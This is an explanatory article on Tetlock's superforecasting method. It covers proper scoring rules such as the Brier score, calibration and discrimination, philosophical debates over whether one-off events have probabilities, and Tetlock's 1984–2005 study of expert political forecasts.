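# Superforecasting: Philip Tetlock's method of scored probabilities for one-off events

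## What a probability forecast is and how it is scored

Superforecasting is a method of predicting public events that the psychologist Philip Tetlock developed with his colleagues. They ask people for numerical probabilities, score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, and from then on rely most on the people with the best scores. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. The name superforecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, called the best 2% of its forecasters in a tournament year superforecasters.

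One question in the tournament's first year asked whether Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012" (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Forecasters answered with a probability from 0% to 100% and could change it until the question closed. The question's wording sets its resolution criteria, the rules the organisers fix in advance for deciding how a question came out. These include a lost confidence vote but not a terrible month in the polls.

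A forecaster who answered 70% put the odds that Berlusconi would leave at seven to three. His departure was a one-off event, so nobody could rerun the autumn of 2011 to count how often he left. The 70% is therefore a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event. A single outcome can't prove it wrong. Berlusconi resigned on 12 November 2011, which makes 70% look better than 40%, but someone who said 40% had also allowed for that.

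Others can check a long run of such answers, however, by comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Calibration is the agreement between the two. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability will happen, and about 20% of those to which she gives 20%. Discrimination is how far her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. It is called resolution in the technical literature, which is confusing because "resolution" also means the settling of a forecasting question.

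Past frequencies also give forecasters a starting point. A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. For Berlusconi, the class might be Italian prime ministers since 1945 or heads of government in a debt crisis, and the base rate depends on which the forecaster picks. Another question from the same year was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of December 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about the rate at which such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods. Some events have no reference class, perhaps because nothing like them has ever happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give war with North Korea as an example and treat its probability simply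 as a statement of belief in light of the evidence.

### The Brier score and its two scales

The usual measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure in 1950 for weather forecasts.

Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and confusing them on a yes-or-no question produces an error of a factor of two. Brier (1950) set out the original in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. A yes-or-no question therefore counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", and the scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). Tetlock's tournaments used this version. The other version counts only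 the squared gap for "yes" and runs from 0 to 1.

Take a forecast of 90%. On the 0–2 scale, if the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. On the 0–1 scale the same forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on the 0–2 scale and 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, whatever happens, and any forecaster with something to contribute on yes-or-no questions ought to do better than that. The 70% for Berlusconi, held without change, earned 0.18 on the 0–2 scale and 0.09 on the 0–1 scale. (In the tournament itself the organisers scored the forecast standing on each day and averaged the days.)

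Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, relates scores on the 0–2 scale to levels of confidence and accuracy. A person who is always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32, about the middle of the tournament field. Someone who is always 93% confident, and right 93% of the time, scores about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters.

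A single score, however, is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The question about the South and East China Seas seemed likely to resolve as "no" until 11 December 2011, three weeks before the deadline, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on that question (0–2 scale), and untrained people working alone averaged 1.31. Steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned roughly the same scores. The trained teams had moved a little further towards the answer that looked right before the stabbing, but they were probably not worse forecasters.

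### Why it pays to report what one believes

Brier wanted a new score because forecasters were gaming the old ones. Weather forecasters who know the scoring formula may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and may then state something other than what they expect. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". A proper scoring rule removes the temptation because forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

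The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes two lines. Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes and q the probability that she reports. On the 0–1 scale she will score (1 − q)² if the event happens, which by her own lights has probability p, and q² if it does not. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

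The penalty has to use the squared gap between forecast and outcome, because the plain gap would reward exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and forecasts q, the expected penalty under the plain gap is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For a belief of 70%, this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster would minimise the penalty by claiming certainty.

Transforming a proper score can bring back the same problem. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a "Brier Index", equal to 100% × (1 − √Brier score) on the 0–1 scale, so that perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%. The index is easier to read than a raw Brier score and leaves the ranking of average scores unchanged. They also describe it as strictly proper, which is wrong. On a single question, the square root undoes the squaring,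 so the score depends on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and the forecaster again has a reason to claim certainty. This distortion fades as the number of questions grows, so the index does little harm when used to present results, but it would be a poor basis for paying forecasters on a few questions.

MacKay (2025) argues in *Who has the best probabilities?* that prizes for coming first do more damage. A forecaster in third place with a few questions left should exaggerate his probabilities, because an honest forecast will probably leave him third. The leader has a motive to be overly cautious. When MacKay was leading his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament in 2010, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities for the last matches than the ones he had calculated.

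Properness also makes small errors of judgment hard to detect, because the expected score is flat around its minimum. A forecast 10 percentage points away from the true probability adds only 0.01 to the expected score on the 0–1 scale, a difference that chance can easily hide. MacKay works out the case in which every event has a true probability of 50%. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has about a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities; over 400 questions, the chance falls to about 2%. The first two years of the US tournament together scored 199 questions. That is enough to tell good forecasters from poor ones, but the exact order near the top of such a table depends a good deal on luck.

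### Other proper rules

Infinitely many scoring rules are proper. Besides the Brier score, two others are widely used. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The spherical rule, which comes from psychology, divides that probability by √(q² + (1 − q)²). All three reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The table gives the penalty for each forecast when the event does not happen, with all three rules adjusted so that 0 is a perfect score.

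| Forecast | Brier (0–1 scale) | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite | 1.00 |

The columns have different units, so penalties can be compared only within a column. When a forecast is wrong, having said 99% instead of 90% doubles the logarithmic penalty but raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth and the spherical penalty by about a ninth. Mellers and colleagues rank the rules in the same order, with the logarithmic rule harshest on extreme overconfidence and the spherical rule mildest.

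MacKay points out that an infinite penalty for one mistake suits some situations, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result has nothing left to bet. In practice, people cap the penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used these rules as rewards when training language models to forecast. They limited all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the logarithmic penalty at about 6.9.

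On questions with three or more possible answers, the Brier score can favor a forecaster who gave the actual result a lower probability. In an example of MacKay's, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gets the worse Brier score, about 0.41 against 0.38 on the 0–2 scale, because the formula also penalizes the probabilities given to the wrong answers, and the penalty is larger when they are concentrated on one answer. The logarithmic rule gives her the better score. This problem cannot arise on questions with only two answers.

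*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, uses the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice of rule made little difference to the findings of the US tournament, whose main effects held up when Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis under all three rules.

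### Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score breaks up exactly into parts that correspond to calibration and discrimination, plus a remainder that the forecaster cannot affect:

score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Computing the parts starts with grouping all forecasts of the same value. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate.

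Suppose a forecaster says 80% ten times and seven of the events happen, then says 20% ten times and three happen. Ten events out of twenty happened, so the base rate is 0.5. On the 0–1 scale:

- calibration error is 0.01, since each group is off by 0.1 (0.8 against 0.7, and 0.2 against 0.3);
- discrimination is 0.04, since each group's share lies 0.2 from the base rate;
- uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

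The score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, and adding up the twenty squared gaps one by one gives the same figure.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to calculate calibration error and discrimination. Correcting the forecaster's probabilities to the frequencies that actually followed turns every 80% into 70% and every 20% into 30%. This lowers her score by 0.01 to 0.21, and that reduction is her calibration error. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The corrected forecasts beat his by 0.04, which is her discrimination.

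That second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because he said 50% and half of the events happened. But he has no discrimination, since he gave every event the same probability. Brier had already worked through a case in which it rained on three of ten days. Saying "30% chance of rain" every day would have scored 0.42 on the 0–2 scale, while the actual, varied forecasts scored 0.19. Bröcker observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that calibration without information is easy to achieve. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistician can always correct poor calibration afterwards by adjusting the numbers, as in Siegert's thought experiment, but cannot add discrimination that the forecasts lacked.

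Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a better forecaster can even be worse calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. But her Brier score is better, 0.0085 against 0.0099 on the 0–1 scale, because her gain in discrimination outweighs her loss in calibration.

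Murphy's method suits a forecaster who answers the same question every day, such as whether it will rain. Geopolitical tournaments mix elections with wars and oil prices. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the parts of the score then depend on how the organisers happen to word the answers. Suppose a forecaster answers twenty questions about whether something will change. She gives every change 20%, and four changes occur. If "yes" always means change, the base rate is 20%, her discrimination is zero and her score is 0.16. Suppose the organisers instead word ten of the questions, including two of the four where change occurred, so that "yes" means no change. Her forecasts become ten of 20% and ten of 80%, the base rate of "yes" becomes 50%, and her discrimination rises to 0.09, although her score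 is still 0.16 and she knows nothing more. Merkle and Hartman's remedy is to reorder the answers at random many times and average the results, which treats all competitors alike but relies on a base rate that doesn't describe anything real. Calibration and discrimination figures from such tournaments are best used to compare forecasters who answered the same questions under the same coding.

### Why scores on different questions do not compare

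A Brier score also has to be judged against the base rate of the event. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives the base rate as the probability of rain scores 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. Where it rains one day in ten, the same method scores 0.09. A score of 0.12 would therefore be impressive in the first place but worse than forecasting the base rate every day in the second.

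When one average covers both close calls and rare events, the close calls affect it most. Paleka and colleagues give the example of fifty questions with a base rate of 50% and fifty with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only states the base rate on the other questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second forecaster therefore ranks higher, which is the wrong order for anyone worried mainly about rare disasters.

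MacKay rejects the fix of dividing each score by the base-rate forecaster's score, because the division also stretches or shrinks the differences that come from skill. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. Organisers instead compare people on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question, because their forecasters chose which ones to answer and could otherwise have gained by picking easy ones. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a relative score that subtracts the crowd's median score on the same question over the same days. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench, which compares language models with human forecasters, ranked its entrants until March 2026 by a Brier score adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty.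 But a difficulty adjustment is only as good as the estimate it uses, and a relative score depends on who else took part. Beating a crowd of superforecasters by 0.02 may take more skill than beating a crowd of beginners by 0.10.

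## Whether a single event can have a probability: the dispute from the 1920s to the 1980s

Frequentists define the probability of an outcome as the share of cases in which it occurs in a long series. A weather forecaster's "30% chance of rain" can be read as a statement about many similar days, but there is no similar series for a 70% chance of Berlusconi leaving office. The strictest frequentists conclude that a one-off event has no probability at all.

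The mathematician Richard von Mises took the strictest view. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that he had argued for more than twenty years that the theory describes only "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance. He required these events to form a series, which he called a collective, that meets two conditions. The share of each outcome must approach a fixed limit as the series grows. That limit must also be the same in any part of the series selected using only earlier results, so a roulette player who bets only after three reds in a row wins no more often than one who bets every time. The limit is the probability, and it belongs to the whole collective. An insurer can therefore state a death rate for a large class of people, but not a probability of death for one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of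 Probability* (2002) quotes von Mises as saying that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". Knowing more about that person's health would not give it one. Yap (2022) still defends von Mises's maxim, "first the collective, then the probability", and argues that no sensible collective can include a unique event.

Few real probabilities meet this standard. Von Mises's collectives are infinite, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "probability of death" has no meaning on his terms even for a million people. No finite run of results limits what the rest of an infinite series might do. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn had proposed a simpler version that counts only actual cases. It avoids infinity, but if someone tosses a coin exactly once, the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, whatever the coin's bias.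 In practice, insurers treat a long record of similar people as close enough to a collective. But then they differ from political forecasters only in having more and better comparable cases, and whether an event has a probability becomes a matter of degree.

### Risk, uncertainty and probabilities without numbers

The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. A champagne producer cannot say which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so treats the breakage as a fixed cost. Fire insurers do the same for buildings, although Knight thought no one would confidently give a "real" probability that a particular building will burn on a particular day. Under uncertainty, people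 cannot form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique", and Knight thought most business decisions were of this kind.

Knight made two concessions that matter for forecasting. He granted that a person who faces a single isolated case behaves the same way under risk and under uncertainty. In both, the person puts an opinion into the form "a successes in b trials" and acts on it. Knight also granted that one person's decisions can be collected to form a group after all. These decisions have a fairly stable element, the quality of the person's judgement, and an accidental element that varies from one decision to the next and partly cancels out. Knight expected little from this method because he saw no way to measure the two elements separately. Forecasting tournaments are an attempt to do so by scoring many people on the same questions.

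In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that this relation often has no numerical value. He went further than Knight in holding that sometimes two probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

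Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to economic life. He did not consider roulette uncertain in his sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. But for the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead, he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they do their best to overlook this awkward fact. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King revived Knight's and Keynes's arguments in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Tournament questions partly overlap with Keynes's examples, since they cover wars and commodity prices, but usually months ahead rather than decades.

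### Probability as a degree of belief

The subjectivists replied that a probability describes a person's state of belief, so it does not matter whether the event can happen again. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, reviewed Keynes's *Treatise* in 1922. Keynes had treated probability as an objective relation between propositions. Ramsey rejected this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. In 1926 he proposed measuring beliefs by the actions they lead to.

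The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the simplest version of this idea. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if Berlusconi leaves office before 1 January 2012 and nothing otherwise. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell it at €70, her probability is 70%.

Money is an imperfect measure of belief, however. People may not think carefully about small stakes, and with large ones an extra euro means more to a poor bettor than to a rich one. A bet can also affect the event, as when someone stakes a fortune on sleeping well. And the winnings may be worthless if the event occurs. Before the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

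Ramsey avoided most of these problems by working from preferences alone. His method has three steps:

1. Find an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and the reverse, she gives heads a probability of one half.
2. Use the coin to build a scale of value. An outcome lies halfway between A and B if she is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for A or B.
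3. Offer her a gamble that yields the best outcome (100 on her scale) if Berlusconi leaves and the worst (0) if he stays. If she values the gamble exactly as much as a certain outcome worth 70, her probability that he leaves is (70 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.7.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, there is exactly one set of probabilities under which she always chooses the option with the highest expected value to her. The theorem does not prove that she actually holds those probabilities. Philosophers have since shown that the same preferences also fit descriptions that use no probabilities, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one description to another.

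### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, because a person whose beliefs break these laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

Suppose someone assigns a 60% probability to Berlusconi leaving office by the deadline and a 60% probability to him staying. She should then consider €60 a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if he leaves, and also for a ticket that pays €100 if he stays. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays €120 and gets back only €100, whether he leaves or stays.

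| | He leaves | He stays |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for the two tickets | −€120 | −€120 |
| The "leaves" ticket pays | €100 | €0 |
| The "stays" ticket pays | €0 | €100 |
| Her result | −€20 | −€20 |

If she had given 40% to each, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for €80, and she would have paid out €100. She avoids a certain loss only if the two probabilities add up to 100%. The same reasoning applies to any set of mutually exclusive events.

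The argument also needs the converse, that no one can make a Dutch book against a person whose probabilities obey the laws. Otherwise the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to obey them. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955. Probabilities that obey the laws are called coherent.

The argument can also be made without money. Building on a theorem of de Finetti's, the philosopher James Joyce showed in 1998 that for any incoherent set of beliefs, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. The Brier score gives a simple example. A forecast of 60% for leaving and 60% for staying scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 on the 0–2 scale, whichever happens. A forecast of 50% for each always scores 0.50, which is better.

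Coherence is a weak requirement, though. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Someone who had given Berlusconi a 1% chance of leaving and a 99% chance of staying would also have been coherent. The Dutch book argument rules out incoherent combinations of probabilities, but it does not show which coherent combination fits the world.

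The Dutch book argument also doesn't show that a person must have a precise number. De Finetti's definition assumes a single price at which she would both buy and sell. But suppose she will pay at most €40 for the "leaves" ticket and sell it for no less than €80. Her matching limits for the "stays" ticket are €20 and €60. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets receives at most €60 and owes her €100. One who buys both from her pays at least €140 and gets €100 back. Neither can make her lose for certain, although her probability is only "somewhere between 40% and 80%". Someone who shares Keynes's doubts can therefore accept the argument and still refuse to give a single figure.

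### The reference class problem

A forecaster who wants more than coherence will usually look for comparable past cases, and then she faces the reference class problem. Venn had noticed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on interpretations of probability, uses his own chance of living to 80 as an example. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups. If probability is frequency, he has many probabilities of reaching 80 rather than one.

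The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, himself a frequentist, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works unless an event belongs to two classes with different frequencies and no one has data on cases that belong to both. Reichenbach thought this problem had no formal solution, and that one could only gather more data on the overlap. Knight had already pointed out a more fundamental problem with narrowing the class. If men were exactly alike and in identical circumstances, he argued, they would all die at once. Narrowing the class until it is perfectly uniform therefore eliminates probability, because every frequency becomes 0 or 1.

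If the choice of class is free, so is the probability. This seems to count against numbers for one-off events, but defenders of such numbers can rightly reply that frequentists face the same problem. Von Mises accepted that a probability exists only relative to a collective and that the same outcome may belong to many collectives. His position is consistent, but an insurer who has to quote a single premium to a single customer must still choose the class by judgement. The need to choose a class is therefore no reason to call the insurer's figure objective and the political forecaster's arbitrary.

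However, it does not give the political forecaster a better reason for her own choice. De Finetti could formally avoid the problem because he asked only for coherence, which doesn't require a reference class. But a forecaster who wants evidence behind her number has to decide which past cases count. Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that the right class would be the one picked out by all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear what is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. She also has fewer cases to work with than the insurer, whose narrow classes may still contain thousands of people, while the class of Italian prime ministers shrinks to a handful after one or two conditions.

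*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools cannot settle the right reference class for one individual but can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions. If two ways of classifying people lead to different predictions for thousands of them, comparing those predictions with the outcomes can show which were worse. This approach suits medicine or lending better than geopolitics, where a tournament has only a few hundred questions.

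### Testing a set of one-off forecasts

Ramsey had already seen that coherence was not enough to make a belief reasonable, so he looked at the habit behind the belief. If someone always expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree of belief for that habit is roughly the share of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Ramsey thus brought frequencies back into the subjectivist account as a standard for judging beliefs.

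The British statistician Philip Dawid turned this standard into a test in 1982. He noted that calibration resembles the frequentist definition of probability but "does not require a background of repeated trials under constant ...". Forecasts in the same group need to share only the number the forecaster gave them, so an election, a coup and a drought can all go into the 70% group. Dawid also thought it better to treat a forecast as an estimate of the outcome itself, which will be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and usually a mistake to treat it as an estimate of some hidden "true" probability.

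In his test, a forecaster gives a probability each day for some event on the next day and learns the result before forecasting again. A critic picks a set of days and compares the forecaster's average probability on those days with the share of events that happened. The critic may choose the days by any rule that uses only what was known before each outcome. Von Mises had put the same restriction on his gamblers, but he applied it to repetitions of one experiment, whereas the events in this test may all be different.

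Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of passing every such test in the long run. The forecaster's own probabilities give the gap between outcome and forecast an expected value of zero on each selected day, whatever has happened before. The gaps therefore tend to cancel out, so their average shrinks towards zero as the number of days grows.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for a finite record. If a forecaster assigns 70% to each of a hundred events under these conditions, she is committed to being about 95% confident that between 61 and 79 of them will happen. If only 50 happen, she can still blame bad luck, but luck that bad is extremely rare by her own probabilities, and no single one of the forecasts could have provided such strong evidence against her.

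Because the critic can choose which days to check, the test is much more demanding than an ordinary calibration check. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says 30% every day. She is perfectly calibrated overall. But if rain comes in spells, it may rain on 60% of the days that follow a rainy day. A critic who selects only those days will find that she forecast a 30% chance of rain but it rained 60% of the time, so she fails the test.

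Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed what happens when the forecaster does not learn each result before making the next forecast. A forecaster who gives the same probability to a group of events she regards as interchangeable then expects to be well calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. In tournaments, many questions are open at once, so forecasters often don't learn one result before forecasting the next, and some questions depend on the same crisis, so they are not independent. Ten forecasts of 70% about the euro could all have failed together in the autumn of 2011, and that would be much weaker evidence against the forecaster than ten independent failures.

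Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, and a sensible one allows for that possibility, but a coherent forecaster must give his own poor calibration a probability of zero. If he learns from a bad record by adjusting his later numbers, he is being incoherent. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical program, trusting them while they work and correcting them when they fail, even though coherence forbids such corrections. Kadane was less troubled. No human being can say in advance how he would respond to every possible future discovery, as a fully coherent forecaster must, and no finite record strictly contradicts a claim about the infinite long run.

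Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent method can correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happens, a question Dawid had left open. For any method, one can describe a world in which the chance of rain differs from the forecast whenever the method gives a certain number, so that it rains on, say, half of the days with a 30% forecast. A forecaster can therefore fail Dawid's test of calibration, so a good record is evidence about the forecaster and her world.

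### Whether a good record supports any single number

Critics can still object that the test applies to the whole set of forecasts and doesn't support any single forecast in it. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and seventy of them happen. If fifty of the events had a real probability of 90% and the other fifty had 50%, her calibration is perfect even though every forecast was wrong by 20 percentage points. A single answer also barely affects the overall score. If a forecaster had given Berlusconi's departure 40% instead of 70%, her average over the 199 questions of the tournament's first two years would have been worse by less than 0.003 on the 0–2 scale.

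A defender can ask how the critic knows that the hundred events were of two kinds. If some sign available beforehand separated them, a critic who selects events by that sign will find that 45 of the first fifty happened and only 25 of the second, and the forecaster fails Dawid's test. A rival who used the sign to forecast 90% and 50% would have averaged 0.17 on the 0–1 scale, against the forecaster's 0.21. Errors in individual forecasts can therefore be detected, provided someone thinks of the right sign and there are enough cases to check it. If no such sign was available to anyone, the critic is comparing the forecasts with probabilities that nobody could have known, and Dawid saw no need to suppose that such probabilities exist.

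Someone who gives this answer no longer claims that 70% was the true probability of Berlusconi's departure, only that the number came from a forecaster whose past probabilities have proved accurate and that no one has shown how to improve on it. That is a good reason for someone who has to act to use her next forecast. Knight also allowed this kind of grouping, in which the class is one person's judgements. But those judgements can be grouped in many ways too. A record on elections a few months away is good evidence for her next election forecast and much poorer evidence for her estimate of the risk of nuclear war, and no formal rule determines how much of the record applies to a new question.

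## Tetlock's study of expert political forecasts, 1984–2005

In the early 1980s, experts advised governments on the Soviet Union without a scored record of their forecasts. In 1984 Tetlock, then 30, was by far the most junior member of a US National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations. David Epstein recounts in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that Tetlock heard renowned experts make confident predictions that flatly contradicted one another, and that counterarguments did not change their minds.

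In *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock recalls a ferocious debate between liberals and conservatives about the Soviet Union. Broadly, liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's tough policies would strengthen the hardliners in Moscow, while conservatives doubted that the Soviet system could reform itself. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began reforms that few people in either camp had expected, but both camps could explain them afterwards. Conservatives credited Reagan's pressure, and liberals thought the failing Soviet economy would have forced reform anyway. Nobody could rerun the 1980s without Reagan to test these explanations, so neither side had to change its mind.

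Historical case studies have the same weakness. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asks whether John F. Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis well. The answer depends on guesses about what would have happened if Kennedy had acted differently, and on how much risk of nuclear war one thinks a president may take. Tetlock accepted that no scoring system could settle such disputes, but he thought two parts of good judgement could be tested: whether experts' beliefs match what happens, and whether those beliefs are consistent and change with the evidence. The first test needed a large number of forecasts, stated precisely enough that anyone could check them.

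### The experts, the questions and the competition

Tetlock recruited 284 volunteers who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists, with an average of more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. He kept their names confidential, which made it easier for well-known people to take part but also meant that a bad forecast would not hurt their public reputations.

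Most questions asked whether something, such as economic growth, political freedom or defence spending, would stay at the status quo, increase or decrease. The experts gave each outcome a probability, with the three adding up to 100%. For quantities such as growth, Tetlock usually set the limits of the status quo at half a standard deviation on either side of the latest value, calculating the standard deviation from the past five or ten years of figures. If an economy had last grown by 2.5% and the standard deviation was 1.5 percentage points, anything between 1.75% and 3.25% counted as the status quo. Setting the limits this way made all three outcomes reasonably likely.

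The shortest forecasts covered about a year, and many covered three to five years. A few covered decades, and Tetlock could score those only much later. The experts answered questions about regions both inside and outside their specialties.

Published counts of the forecasts vary. Tetlock and his colleagues put the number at about 29,000 in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since at three probabilities per question it would cover about 27,500 questions, which is close to the smaller figure.

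Tetlock compared the experts with several competitors:

- experts from other fields, whom he called "dilettantes", and a group of psychology undergraduates at Berkeley;
- a rule that gave each of the three answers the same probability, which became famous as the dart-throwing chimpanzee;
- simple rules that used base rates or assumed that a country's recent past would continue;
- statistical models that predicted a series, such as inflation, from its own earlier values and those of related series.

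### Calibration, discrimination and the chimpanzee

The experts were badly calibrated. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock names this overconfidence as that book's major finding.

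The experts could still tell likely events from unlikely ones, though they exaggerated the difference. Events they called "sure things" happened 73% of the time, while those they gave "little or no chance" happened 15% of the time.

Tetlock divided discrimination by the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition to get the percentage of the variation in outcomes that a set of forecasts explains. In his book, even the best human forecasters explained no more than about 20%. Simple extrapolation from each country's recent past explained 25–30%, and the most sophisticated statistical models explained 47% on average. If each of the three answers comes true a third of the time, always giving the base rate scores 0.22 per answer on the 0–1 scale. Perfectly calibrated forecasts that explained 20% of the variation would score 0.18, and those that explained 47% would score 0.12.

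Models of this kind need a series of past numbers, which exists for inflation or defence spending but hardly for the end of apartheid, so comparing them with the experts requires some care. The comparison with the simple rules is more informative, because anyone could have used those rules and the experts already had all the information they required.

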